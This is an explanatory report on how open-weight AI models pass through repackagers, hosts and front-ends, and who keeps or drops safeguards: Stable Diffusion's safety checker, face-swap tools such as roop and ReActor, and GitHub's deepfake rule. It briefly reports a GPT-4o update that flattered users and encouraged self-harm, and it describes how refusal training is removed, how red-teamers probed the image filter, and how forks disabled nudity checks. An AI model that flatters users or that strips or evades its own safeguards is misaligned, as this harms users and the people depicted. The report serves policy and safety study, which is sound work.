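# Who decides the safeguards when community software packages open-weight AI models

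## Open-weight models, the software around them, and where safeguards sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns a question into an answer or a caption into a picture. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published language models this way, and the image generator Stable Diffusion is open-weight too. Developers usually add safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop a model from producing or spreading harmful output, such as training that makes it decline certain requests or a filter that blocks certain images. But most people run these models through software written by someone other than the developer, and often from copies that someone else has altered. The people who write that software or alter those copies decide which safeguards to keep.

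Many people call these models open source, which is usually inaccurate. Open-source software comes with few conditions on what others do with it, and most developers of open-weight models withhold their training data and training code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama models as an example. They have restrictive licence terms, and Meta supplies only the code needed to run them.

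### What a developer gives up

When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it handles every request, so it can watch for abuse, limit the number of requests, close accounts, tighten filters quickly or take the model offline. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists controls like these, none of which work on a downloaded copy.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If that model had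 shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. It also wrote that businesses would have to build for themselves some of the protections that come with its hosted products, and that others would "make and implement their own decisions about how to keep those systems safe".

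If Hugging Face or GitHub takes down a model's files, many casual misusers will not find another copy, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But people who saved the files can keep using them and can upload them elsewhere.

Open-weight models are useful largely because their developers don't control how people run or modify them. A clinic can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model that its developer never meant for them. These models are also capable enough to be worth misusing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

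### From developer to user

Meta's Muse Glimmer is an example of how a model gets from developer to user. Meta released the model, which has 30 billion parameters and accepts text and images, on 10 August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced the same day that several programs supported it, including llama.cpp, free software that runs language models on ordinary computers. The model is under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets others change the model and pass it on. The licence contains no use restriction, a term that forbids certain uses of a model.

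A downstream modifier is anyone who changes a model and passes it on. Modifiers commonly make a fine-tune, a version trained further for a purpose such as drafting legal documents or writing fiction. A lighter method produces a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts a model to, say, one drawing style or one person's face. Some modifiers deliberately weaken or remove a model's trained refusals to make an uncensored model.

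Other people change only how a model is packaged. Muse Glimmer's full weights take up 55.73 GB, too much for nearly any home graphics card. In *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, the Hugging Face user bartowski offers more than two dozen smaller versions, made by storing the weights less precisely, and recommends a 17.31 GB version to undecided visitors. Each is a repackaged copy, meaning a model that somebody, usually a third party, has converted or compressed to run on ordinary computers. Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF* is another, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) accompanies a conversion by Meta itself. Users therefore have at least three sources to choose from.

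The copy sits on a host, a site that stores and distributes models or code. Hugging Face is one, GitHub is the usual host for code, and Civitai specialises in image models. People then use the model through a front-end, which can be a web interface, a desktop program or a hosted demo. bartowski names seven programs besides llama.cpp that can open the Muse Glimmer files. One is LM Studio, a desktop program built on llama.cpp, and the instructions in Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio* amount to pressing a button marked "Use this model". A software project's maintainers decide what goes into it. If the code is open, anyone who dislikes their decisions can start a fork, a separately maintained copy of the project.

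So a person who chats with Muse Glimmer at home may depend on choices by Meta, bartowski, Hugging Face, the maintainers of llama.cpp and the company behind LM Studio, though only Meta trained the model. Repackaged models make up a large share of downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records, counting at most one download per user per day. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, three groups that mainly convert other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. Longpre and colleagues concede that downloads are only a rough measure of use, but that is unlikely to explain the ranking. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes repackaging as the step that turns a "published" model into a "deployable" one.

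### Seven places for a safeguard

Control over safeguards is spread across many parties. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, worked with GitHub to hold a workshop on this problem in April 2024. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of the workshop, divides the work among original developers, people who adapt models, hosts and makers of applications. To limit sexual images of real people made without their consent, for example, developers can screen such material out of the training data, and they or the adapters can add filters. Hosts can remove models built to make these images, and application makers can detect the images and let users report them.

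Some safeguards stay in place until somebody works against them. Others vanish if the next person in the chain simply doesn't include them.

| Where the safeguard sits | Who controls it | What a later party must do to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, with harmful material filtered out | The original developer, before release | Act deliberately: teach or supply the missing material |
| Refusal training, stored in the weights | The original developer, then anyone who trains the model further | Usually act deliberately, though ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it by accident |
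| Separate filter or guard model | The developer offers it; whoever assembles the software decides whether to use it | Leave it out |
| System prompt | The front-end's maker, and often the user | Leave it out or write another |
| Front-end setting | The front-end's maintainers, or those of a fork | Change the setting or the code; in a new front-end, leave it out |
| Host rule | The host | Act deliberately: move to another host. The rule has no hold on copies already downloaded |
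| Licence | The rights holder | Ignore the terms, or leave them out when uploading a copy; the legal duty may remain |

Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests. It works by changing the weights, so copies of the weights include its effects. bartowski did not have to do anything to keep whatever refusals Meta trained into Muse Glimmer. But compression alters the weights slightly, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the changes that developers should test their safeguards against.

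Tse and colleagues also describe a less obvious way that safeguards can weaken. Fine-tuning on common, harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so someone who trains a model to draft contracts may publish a less guarded one without knowing. They wrote their framework for Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself.

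A guard model is a second model that screens a language model's inputs or outputs, and it is distributed separately. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents one such model and leaves developers to decide "how, if at all" to use its conclusions. Someone who packages gpt-oss without the guard model has not removed any code, and quite possibly no one decided to leave the guard model out.

System prompts are just as easy to lose. A system prompt is a set of instructions, placed before the conversation, that shapes how a language model behaves. A company might use one to keep a homework assistant off certain subjects. The chat template, the format that marks text as system prompt, user message or model reply, reserves a spot for it. In the template that bartowski prints for Muse Glimmer, that spot is a placeholder for whoever runs the model to fill in. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank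 system instructions above those of the application's developer, and the developer's above the user's, so software that puts text under the wrong label also gives it the wrong rank.

Host rules and licences act on people, so their reach is uneven. Uploading a model requires an account, so a host knows who uploads it but often knows little about who downloads it. Partnership on AI therefore judges that enforcement works better on uploaders. A licence typically depends on the rights holder or their agent to enforce it. According to Tse and colleagues, the original model's use restrictions do not reliably carry over when people upload altered copies.

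Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, which makes it less clear who is accountable for a harm. If a developer offers a filter, a packager omits it and a front-end doesn't support it, each can say with some justification that the decision was someone else's.

### Defaults

Whether a safeguard reaches the user depends heavily on the default, which is what the software does if the user changes nothing. The front-end may run every picture through a filter that the user can disable only by editing the code. It may have the filter on by default but let the user turn it off in the settings. It may include the filter but leave it off until the user turns it on. Or it may have no filter, in which case a user who wants one has to find and connect it.

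Programs of the two middle kinds look alike in a list of features because both "support" filtering, but if a person never opens the settings, one kind filters and the other doesn't.

These states belong to a particular package, not to the model. A company's hosted demo might filter everything while a desktop program runs the same weights with no filter. Front-ends have also differed in how they handle the safety checker, a separate classifier released with Stable Diffusion that blacks out images it flags as sexual. "Hard to change" also depends on who is trying. Refusal training is about as fixed as a safeguard gets for someone typing into a chat window, but much less fixed for someone equipped to retrain the model.

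Default safeguards may still matter even if a skilled user can undo them. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that researches AI risks, published *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The paper notes that anyone can trivially disable a safeguard that sits outside the model, but it lists three uses for one. Such a safeguard protects against accidental harm, as when a person gets a violent or sexual picture without asking for it. It also protects against harmful use by unsophisticated people, who may lack the skill to get past a filter. Finally, it gives companies that build products on the model a safeguard they can adopt instead of making their own or doing without.

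This is expert judgement. The researchers don't count how many people leave a filter on, and they describe their ratings of the techniques as best guesses. To reduce the risk of a release, they favour careful selection of training data over removable filters. Tse and colleagues list the same three benefits, but they cite the Institute for them, so the two documents count as one opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives that opinion some support, saying that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards.

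The argument is weak where it relies on users' lack of skill. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. They argue that what passes between the groups matters more than what any one group can do alone. Once a capable team removes the safeguards and uploads the result, ordinary users can download and run it like any other model. Those users are no more likely to change the settings than before, so they get whatever the last packager chose, which could be a model with its filter on or one with its refusals removed.

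## Stable Diffusion's image filter in community interfaces

Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI announced a version for researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model to the public on 22 August. People could download the weights, a reference script for running them, and a safety checker that examined each finished picture. Anyone who wrote a new front-end for the weights therefore had to decide whether to include the checker, and several of those decisions are still recorded in code and documentation.

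### A late addition

The first researchers to receive the model got it without the safety filter. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the filter arrived only three days before the public release. The filter's weights are dated 20 August in *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022), the repository of CompVis, the Munich research group that helped create the model.

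The code came from outside that group. In *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'*, Esser merged work by Patrick von Platen, a developer of Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators. After the merge, the reference script passed every finished picture through the checker and saved the checked version. The script's README, which ecosyste.ms' *Stable Diffusion* reproduces, documents more than twenty options, none of which turns the checker off. The README also advises against using the weights in a product or service without additional safety mechanisms.

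Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* is less strict about the filter. It describes a classifier "included by default" that removes outputs which "may not be desired by the model user", and says its parameters can be "readily adjusted". By this description, the classifier is mainly a convenience for the user, so a maintainer who lets users decide whether to filter images could fairly claim to be following Stability AI's approach.

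### How the checker decides

The checker relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a vector, in this case a list of 768 numbers, and it tends to give similar vectors to a picture and a phrase that describes it. The checker had no documentation to speak of, so Rando and colleagues worked out the procedure from the code:

1. Stable Diffusion makes a picture from the user's description.
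2. CLIP converts the picture into a vector, *v*.
3. The checker compares *v* with 17 stored vectors, each made from a word or phrase such as "nude".
4. If any of the 17 similarities exceeds the threshold for that concept, the user gets a black image.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*v*, *c*) = (*v* · *c*) / (‖*v*‖ × ‖*c*‖)

To get the top half, multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. The bottom half is the length of one vector times the length of the other. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The checker blacks out the picture if, for at least one concept *i*,

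cos(*v*, *cᵢ*) > *tᵢ* − *a*

where *tᵢ* is that concept's threshold and *a* is normally zero. Three more stored vectors, the "special care" concepts, stand for children. If the picture is close enough to any of them, *a* becomes 0.01 and all 17 thresholds drop by that amount. (The pseudocode in the paper has these two cases swapped, but its prose is clear.)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the picture's vector is *v* = (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and one stored concept's vector is *c* = (6, −3, 2), which has length 7. Their dot product is 6 − 6 + 4 = 4, so their similarity is 4 / (3 × 7), or about 0.190. This is below a threshold of 0.195, so the picture passes. If the picture also resembles a special care concept, the threshold falls to 0.185 and the checker blacks it out.

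The filter's thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.22, so a shift of 0.01 is a quarter of that range. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a text for the model's documentation, natolambert writes that people chose these values by hand.

### What it catches and what it gets wrong

The developers published the 17 vectors but not the phrases they represent. natolambert says they withheld the phrases to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, but the developers told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers recovered 15 of the phrases exactly, and later learned that a plain list was already in a little-known repository belonging to LAION, the organisation whose image collection supplied the training data.

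All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, not violence or gore, and the researchers easily produced violent pictures that the checker let through. It also let through realistic pictures of real people in situations that never happened.

The checker also blacked out harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump near one of the stored concepts, which would be hard to guess from reading the code. Boykis (2022) got a black square instead of dolphins while illustrating a blog post.

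These are anecdotes, and Rando and colleagues say they did not test exhaustively. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested the checker on a larger scale, running it and other classifiers on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images labelled by hand. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that were unsafe with the share of unsafe images that the classifier caught. A perfect classifier scores 1.

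On sexual images, the checker scored 0.833 for real photographs and 0.727 for AI-generated pictures, which it was designed to check. Its overall score of 0.785 was the highest of the four small classifiers that could detect such images, and not far below the 0.847 scored by GPT-4V, a much larger OpenAI model. On AI-generated pictures alone, a small classifier trained on such pictures scored higher than the checker, at 0.815.

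An F1 score doesn't show whether a classifier misses too much or flags too much. The labels are also debatable. The annotators agreed only moderately, and they counted artistic nudity as unsafe, which Qu and colleagues acknowledge is open to question. A painter using Stable Diffusion might consider some of the checker's "misses" correct.

Rando and colleagues argued that the missing documentation had kept application developers from assessing the risks and adding stronger filters where they needed them. The lack of documentation must also have made the checker harder to defend. A maintainer deciding whether to keep it in the autumn of 2022 could see that it sometimes blacked out innocent pictures, but had little evidence of its benefits to weigh against that.

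### Front-ends for home computers

AUTOMATIC1111, a web interface that people run on their own machines, is known by its maintainer's username. It used to offer the checker as a setting labelled "Filter NSFW content" ("not safe for work", slang for sexual or otherwise explicit material), which was off by default. AUTOMATIC later deleted both the setting and the 42-line file behind it in a change titled *remove NSFW filter and its dependency*. The change's message continues, "if you still want it, find it in the extensions section".

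When AUTOMATIC took the filter out of the core program, the default stayed the same. People who had never opened the settings had no filter before or after the change. Anyone who had turned the filter on would have lost it on updating, until they found and installed the extension. The same change added a general connection point where the filter had been. The program uses it to pass each finished batch of pictures to whatever extensions the user has installed.

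InvokeAI, another interface for home use, let users decide whether to turn on its image filter. InvokeAI's *NSFW Checker*, a documentation page dated 30 November 2022, explains that the installer asks whether the checker should be on by default and stores the answer. Nobody can finish installing InvokeAI without choosing, so it has no default in the usual sense. If the checker is on, it blurs flagged pictures and adds a warning icon.

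The page describes several faults in the checker. It occasionally flags innocuous images and frequently misses violent ones, though it rarely misses sexual ones, so the team prefers the name "NSFW checker" to "safety checker". The checker uses 1.2 GB of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 GB that Stable Diffusion 1.5 needs, so it won't run properly on cards with less than 6 GB. It also adds about a second to each picture. Users who chose to watch a picture take shape could briefly see a coarse version of it before the blur appeared.

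According to InvokeAI's page, one reason to have the checker is that Stable Diffusion sometimes produces sexual images that nobody asked for. The UK AI Security Institute later gave preventing this kind of accidental harm as one use for removable filters. InvokeAI also warns that running a public server without a filter may be illegal in some places.

In ComfyUI, where users build an image-making process by connecting boxes called nodes, third-party add-ons provide the checker. ComfyOnline's *ComfyUI-safety-checker* describes one that replaces flagged images with black ones and lets the user adjust its sensitivity. ecosyste.ms' *ComfyUI Safety Checker* describes another that offers the same checker alongside a second classifier. Neither add-on filters images unless the user installs it and connects its node.

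### A library that follows the model

Diffusers is a library, so its direct users are mostly programmers, and their decisions affect everyone who uses their programs. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the safety checker was on by default because its weights were in the model's repository and the library loaded them along with the model's other components.

Version 0.5.1 gave programmers an official way to run the model without the safety checker. The release notes, as reproduced by Safety CLI, list the change as "more customizable options for safety checker" and credit it to von Platen, whose code had originally added the checker to the reference script. In *Lesson 9 official topic*, a discussion on the fast.ai programming course's forum, a participant welcomed the change for experiments and research. The participant also asked readers never to use the option in demos, production services or anything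 else facing the public, and warned that doing so might breach the model's licence.

Some developers wanted an option between blacking out flagged pictures and not checking at all. Lightrun's *Allow safety checker pipeline configuration that returns boolean array* reproduces a request from one who pointed out that a program could do only one or the other. The developer wanted the checker to indicate whether it had flagged a picture without altering it, so that a website could cover the picture with a warning for adults to click through, as Reddit does.

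The default changed again with Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. On 24 November 2022 patrickvonplaten (2022), in *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*, edited that model's repository so that Diffusers would stop warning programmers that the checker was missing. The edit came with no explanation, but the checker may have seemed less necessary for a model trained on fewer sexual images. Users who wanted the checker now had to add it themselves. In Hugging Face's *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline*, a user of the next version asked how to put it back.

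Diffusers never fully dropped its safety checker requirement, and Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* shows that the setting for it is still on by default for at least one Stable Diffusion variant.

Because the checker was in the model's repository, people could also pass it on by copying the repository. The one for waifu-diffusion, a fine-tune for anime-style pictures, included it. In December 2022, *Delete safety_checker* (yoriy0, 2022) proposed removing it, but the proposal conflicted with other edits and could not be merged as it stood. The checker stayed in a copied repository unless someone removed it, whereas the author of a new front-end had to add it.

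### Companies that run the model for others

Replicate runs models on its own servers, and customers can use them through its website or connect their own software through an API. Replicate's *Safety checking* says the company turns on a safety checker for everything generated on the website with SDXL (a later Stable Diffusion model), Flux (an image model from Black Forest Labs), and "all derivative fine-tunes" of either. API customers can turn it off, for example if they prefer another company's filter. Replicate describes its checker as covering violence as well as nudity, so it is evidently broader than the 2022 one.

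Replicate's rule on fine-tunes takes the filtering decision away from people who modify models. If someone trains a version of SDXL and publishes it without a filter, that choice applies to people who download the files, but visitors to Replicate's website still get filtered images. Replicate can do this because it runs the model itself, so it has control that developers lose when they publish weights.

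Some newer software also includes the 2022 checker. In May 2024, rickstaa (2024), in *feat(text-to-image): integrate NSFW safety checker*, added it to the program that handles AI jobs for Livepeer, a video-processing network. The checker was at first an option that notified users of flagged images, but rickstaa turned it on by default before the change was finished.

### Why the decisions differ

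| Software | Where it usually runs | What happens if the user changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reference script, August 2022 | The user's computer | The checker runs |
| AUTOMATIC1111, before the deletion | The user's computer | No filtering; the checker is in the settings |
| AUTOMATIC1111, after the deletion | The user's computer | No filtering; the checker is an extension |
| InvokeAI, November 2022 | The user's computer | Whatever the user chose at installation |
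| Diffusers | A programmer's computer or server | The checker runs if the model's repository supplies it |
| ComfyUI | The user's computer | No filtering by the checker; it comes in add-ons |
| Replicate's website | Replicate's servers | A checker runs, on fine-tunes too |

Saving memory is a good reason to leave the checker off on a home computer. By InvokeAI's figures, the checker raised the memory requirement by about a third, which could stop the program from running on a cheap graphics card. It also added a second per picture, which InvokeAI says is generally not noticeable. The checker probably needs less memory now, because CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* lists a 608 MB version beside the original 1.22 GB file.

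But saving graphics memory can't explain why AUTOMATIC deleted the filter, because the deleted code loaded the checker only for users who had turned the filter on. The code did require every installation to include the Diffusers library, and the title of the change mentions that dependency. Routine code cleanup would be enough to explain the deletion, though AUTOMATIC may also have had other reasons.

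False positives are a weaker explanation, because everyone had them. InvokeAI and Replicate both admit to them in writing, yet InvokeAI asked its users to choose whether to use the checker and Replicate left it on. How much a false positive mattered compared with a miss depended on who was running the model. For someone working alone at home, a black square in place of a dolphin is an annoyance with no benefit, while a company with a public website may prefer wrongly blocking a few pictures to showing one explicit picture to a visitor who didn't want it.

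The maintainers' own views are hard to determine. AUTOMATIC's message gives no opinion on whether people should filter their images. Hugging Face published its principles in March 2023, in *Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library*, to guide maintainers' technical decisions. The full text, *Diffusers’ Ethical Guidelines*, describes a "collective responsibility to our users" to anticipate and reduce risks. But by then Diffusers had already made the checker optional and silenced the warning for Stable Diffusion 2, so the guidelines can't have shaped either decision.

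Whether the operator serves the public explains more than any of these. The best evidence is Replicate, which treats the same models in two ways. It keeps the checker on for its own website, where it shows pictures directly to visitors, but lets API customers decide for the software they run between Replicate and the public. The checker presumably makes the same mistakes in both cases. The advice on the fast.ai forum and InvokeAI's warning about servers also distinguish private experiments from public services.

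This tendency has exceptions. *stable diffusion docker*, a community package that people can run on their own machines, kept the safety checker on by default but let users skip it. Its maintainers chose differently from AUTOMATIC, although they faced much the same memory demands and false positives.

### The watermark

The reference script had a second safeguard, an invisible watermark. It hid a signal in each picture's pixels so that anyone who later came across the picture could use software to identify it as machine-made. Unlike the checker, the watermark did not block any pictures.

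InvokeAI left out watermarking after its team tested the library and concluded that it was probably adding marks but that the current version could not read them back. The team promised to offer watermarks if a working version appeared. Meanwhile, InvokeAI stored the prompt and settings used to generate each image in the file's metadata, which records much more than a watermark does but is separate from the image itself.

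InvokeAI noted that several other Stable Diffusion packages offered the watermark, and the reference script for Stable Diffusion 2 still added one. AUTOMATIC's deletion removed only the filter. Even so, the watermark had fewer defenders than the filter. A user who dislikes unexpected nudity has a reason to want a filter, whereas a missing watermark does not affect the person making the picture and is not visible.

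## Face-swap tools, their forks and GitHub's rule on deepfake software

A face-swap tool puts one person's face onto another person's body in a photo or video. Filmmakers and satirists use these tools, and so do people who make pornography of others without their consent. The maintainers who dropped Stable Diffusion's safety checker could treat a nudity filter as a matter of user taste. That reasoning works badly for face-swapping, because a missing filter usually puts someone other than the user at the greatest risk.

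roop, ReActor and FaceFusion are closely related face-swap programs whose maintainers made different decisions about filtering nudity. All of them had code on GitHub, which in 2024 adopted a rule on software for making deepfakes, realistic fake pictures or videos of real people.

### roop

roop needs only one picture of the new face. Users don't have to collect a set of pictures or train anything, because the program relies on models that InsightFace, a face-analysis project, had already trained. Such a model takes a face and a picture and produces a new picture. It has nothing comparable to a language model's refusals, so any check for nudity has to come from the program around it.

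The final README (the introductory text on a project's page) of *Roop* mentions measures against "inappropriate content, such as nudity". It also explains why the author ended the project. While the author was on a break in July and August 2023, another developer with permission to change the code added a "problematic video" to the documentation. Someone alerted the author two weeks later. The author called the incident "a complete breach of trust" and no longer wanted to oversee software "with such ethical issues".

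The filter was meant to check users' pictures and videos, not the project's documentation, so it was irrelevant here. For those two weeks, the project had nobody watching the other developers.

Roop's author told users that they could keep running it without updates, and other people continued its development. The changelog of *roop unleashed*, a fork, lists releases on 11 August and 16 October 2023. Another fork had "nsfw" in its name, and hacksider forked that one as roop-cam. Roop-cam has 54 forks of its own, although hacksider archived it in May 2024 (*roop-cam Discussions*).

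### ReActor

A developer called Gourieff built ReActor from roop and released it as a desktop program and as add-ons for AUTOMATIC1111 and ComfyUI. In *ReActor 1.0.3 Portable*, Gourieff advertised the desktop version as having "no forced NSFW filter" and told people to use it on their own responsibility. Users could still turn the filter on in the settings.

A disclaimer further down the same page described "a built-in check" to stop the software from working on nudity, graphic content or war footage. Gourieff apparently kept this paragraph from roop after changing the feature it described. Someone who read only the disclaimer would have thought the filter was compulsory.

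GitHub disabled ReActor around January 2025. RunComfy's *ReActor Node for ComfyUI* dates the original add-on's last update to 6 January and lists about 1,780 GitHub stars for it. Gourieff then published a new version. According to its README, reproduced in ComfyDeploy's *How comfyui-reactor-node works in ComfyUI?*, this version is "based on blocked ReActor" and now has a nudity detector. The list of changes gives the reason as "to not violate GitHub rules". The AUTOMATIC1111 add-on also came back with a detector, and SourcePulse lists it as *sd-webui-reactor-sfw*.

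A host got a safeguard put back into a program whose maintainer had made it optional. Gourieff's explanation leaves little doubt about the cause, which is rare in the history of these filters. The effect on users is harder to judge, because anyone who had already installed the old version could keep using it, and Gourieff gives no figures for how well the new detector works.

The disclaimer also changed. Gourieff had promised a built-in check when it was optional, but removed that sentence from the new README after adding a detector to satisfy GitHub.

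### FaceFusion

FaceFusion's *LICENSE.md* (2023) names Henry Ruhs as the copyright holder. Gourieff credits Ruhs as the most active contributor to the original roop. FaceFusion's developers kept their filter compulsory, whereas Gourieff made roop's optional. FaceFusion's *FAQ* explains why the program stops after analysing a user's file: "We don't allow NSFW content due to ethical considerations."

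FaceFusion also made the filter harder to tamper with. Its *models-3.3.0* files include a nudity classifier with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If someone alters the classifier file, the hash no longer matches, and software that checks it can detect the change. The other models in the collection have hashes too, so the developers may have wanted to catch damaged downloads as much as tampering.

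A hash can't protect a program from someone who rewrites it. On Hugging Face, dangitdarnit proposed a change to a third-party copy of FaceFusion in *Update facefusion/content_analyser.py*, with the description "Allows nsfw", and the copy's owner accepted it. After users of another copy complained of seeing explicit images that belonged to other people, its owner replied in *Legal issue(s)* that the copy installed FaceFusion as published, with its filter untouched. The owner suspected a memory fault at Hugging Face. Visitors to the two copies would have found different rules in the same program, depending on who had put it online.

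### The campaign against GitHub

GitHub acted against deepfake software before it had a specific rule. In 2019 it took down copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude pictures from photos of clothed women. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) contrasts that swift response with GitHub's treatment of Faceswap, a general face-swapping project that stayed up. According to a letter to GitHub from NCOSE (2024), GitHub also suspended AUTOMATIC1111 in late 2022 because the project provided add-on files that helped people make sexual images of apparent minors, and restored it after the maintainers removed the links.

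In 2024 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, put GitHub on its "Dirty Dozen List" of companies it accuses of enabling sexual exploitation. In its letter, NCOSE objected to AUTOMATIC1111's lack of a default content filter. NCOSE's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* also complained that copies of DeepNude were still on GitHub, and that DeepFaceLab, a leading deepfake program, sent users to MrDeepFakes, a website for sexual deepfakes of celebrities and other women.

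Some of NCOSE's evidence is weak. It counted 68 search results for "deepnude" on GitHub in February 2024, up from 54 the previous May, but a search by name can also find tools for detecting such images. It attributes 95% of deepfakes to DeepFaceLab without giving a source. It also describes LAION-5B, a training dataset, as a generative AI platform. But its complaint about DeepFaceLab's links was specific enough to check, and was the one GitHub took up with the maintainer.

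GitHub announced its proposed rule on its blog in April and took public comments for 30 days, although NCOSE says GitHub introduced the rule "quietly" in May, a month after the list came out. The campaign may have added pressure, but the reasons GitHub gave were the year's elections, several prominent cases of fake sexual images, and a wave of proposed laws.

### What the rule covers

The original wording in GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* banned any project "designed for" making non-consensual intimate images or disinformation with synthetic media, and any that would "encourage, promote, support, or suggest" doing so. "Designed for" refers to the software's purpose, while the other verbs cover what its maintainers say and do. GitHub could therefore allow one project and ban another with identical code if the second project's maintainers advertised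 it for undressing classmates.

GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, the public discussion of the proposal, begins with a user asking whether it would ban Stable Diffusion and programs such as AUTOMATIC1111 and ComfyUI. A GitHub employee replied that the rule would not affect general-purpose tools. The employee compared it to GitHub's malware policy, which lets security researchers share code that exploits software flaws but bans hosting projects that are being used in active attacks.

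Another user asked about uncensored models and methods for making them. GitHub staff answered that in general the rule would not prohibit the models, or code and documentation for research. It would apply to projects made specifically to produce nonconsensual intimate images or disinformation. GitHub therefore allowed most work on removing refusals from language models.

The commenters' best objection was that people could make deepfakes with the exempt tools. The user who had asked about Stable Diffusion pointed out that people often train a LoRA on a particular person and can then generate any image of that person, including intimate ones. The user argued that the rule would prevent very little if GitHub allowed all the software for doing this. Someone else asked what would happen if a tool "simply markets itself as something else".

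GitHub's employee answered that banning purpose-built projects would reduce the supply of tools "configured for harm to a mass audience". This is a narrower aim than preventing deepfakes. Someone using a general image generator still has to find or train a LoRA and learn to use it, whereas an undressing program requires only a photo. The objection still holds for people willing to do that work.

The version that GitHub publishes today differs from the 2024 proposal. It mentions large language models by name and bans projects aimed at three kinds of material: sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, and sexually explicit media of people without their consent. The disinformation clause isn't there. It also lists what GitHub may examine:

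- how the maintainers have configured the project
- how they market it
- what the README and other documentation contain
- which outside sites the project links to
- what kind of support the maintainers give

GitHub may also consider other relevant facts. The list partly addresses the worry about marketing, since a maintainer who changes only the description can still break the rule through the configuration, the links or the help given to users.

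GitHub's rule doesn't require a nudity filter. A missing filter can count against a project as part of its configuration, but GitHub judges that in context. This helps explain why AUTOMATIC1111 could stay on GitHub with no filter in its core program, while ReActor could not, even with an optional one. AUTOMATIC1111 can make pictures of anything, whereas ReActor only swapped faces and was advertised as having no forced filter. Gourieff doesn't say which of these GitHub objected to, so this explanation is an inference.

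GitHub's policy manager, Margaret Tucker, gave the deepfake rule as an example in *Code Is Different*, a 2025 talk on why code needs different moderation from other content. In her slides, she pairs it with security research as a case of "dual use", meaning the same code can serve good and bad ends. She also warns about the "network effects of takedowns", which matter because one project's code on GitHub may be part of many others.

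### The DeepFaceLab exchange

DeepFaceLab had respectable users, but its page also led visitors to MrDeepFakes. Vice linked the program to viral videos of Kendrick Lamar and *The Mandalorian*, and to an advertisement for the Belgian football association.

Its maintainer, iperov, protested in the public discussion that GitHub would remove the project in three days even though it had no working direct links to intimate content. iperov warned that such removals would drive deepfake developers underground and leave nothing for training deepfake detectors. iperov had meant to publish a new face-replacement method but said it would now go only to "VIP customers".

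A GitHub employee replied that the company did not want to push this research out of public view. GitHub had contacted iperov in advance because it hoped DeepFaceLab would stay public with "a few modifications", and it offered more time. The employee said GitHub would from then on expect projects not to link to sites that promote and distribute non-consensual intimate images.

iperov later reported that GitHub's support team had asked for the removal of the links to MrDeepFakes. The links led only to the site's forum, iperov objected, and nothing guaranteed that GitHub wouldn't remove the project a year later under some new policy.

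GitHub asked iperov to remove a link to a forum whose community used the software for abuse. It didn't ask iperov to add a filter, change the code or stop people from making pornography with it. Removing a link is a small change, but a forum can matter as much to a newcomer as the program, because people learn there how to get good results.

In October 2024 NCOSE listed DeepFaceLab among the projects "removed from GitHub" as a result of the policy. It did not say whether GitHub had taken the project down or iperov had withdrawn it. If NCOSE is right, this was not the outcome GitHub's employee had hoped for.

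### How deepfake developers saw their responsibility

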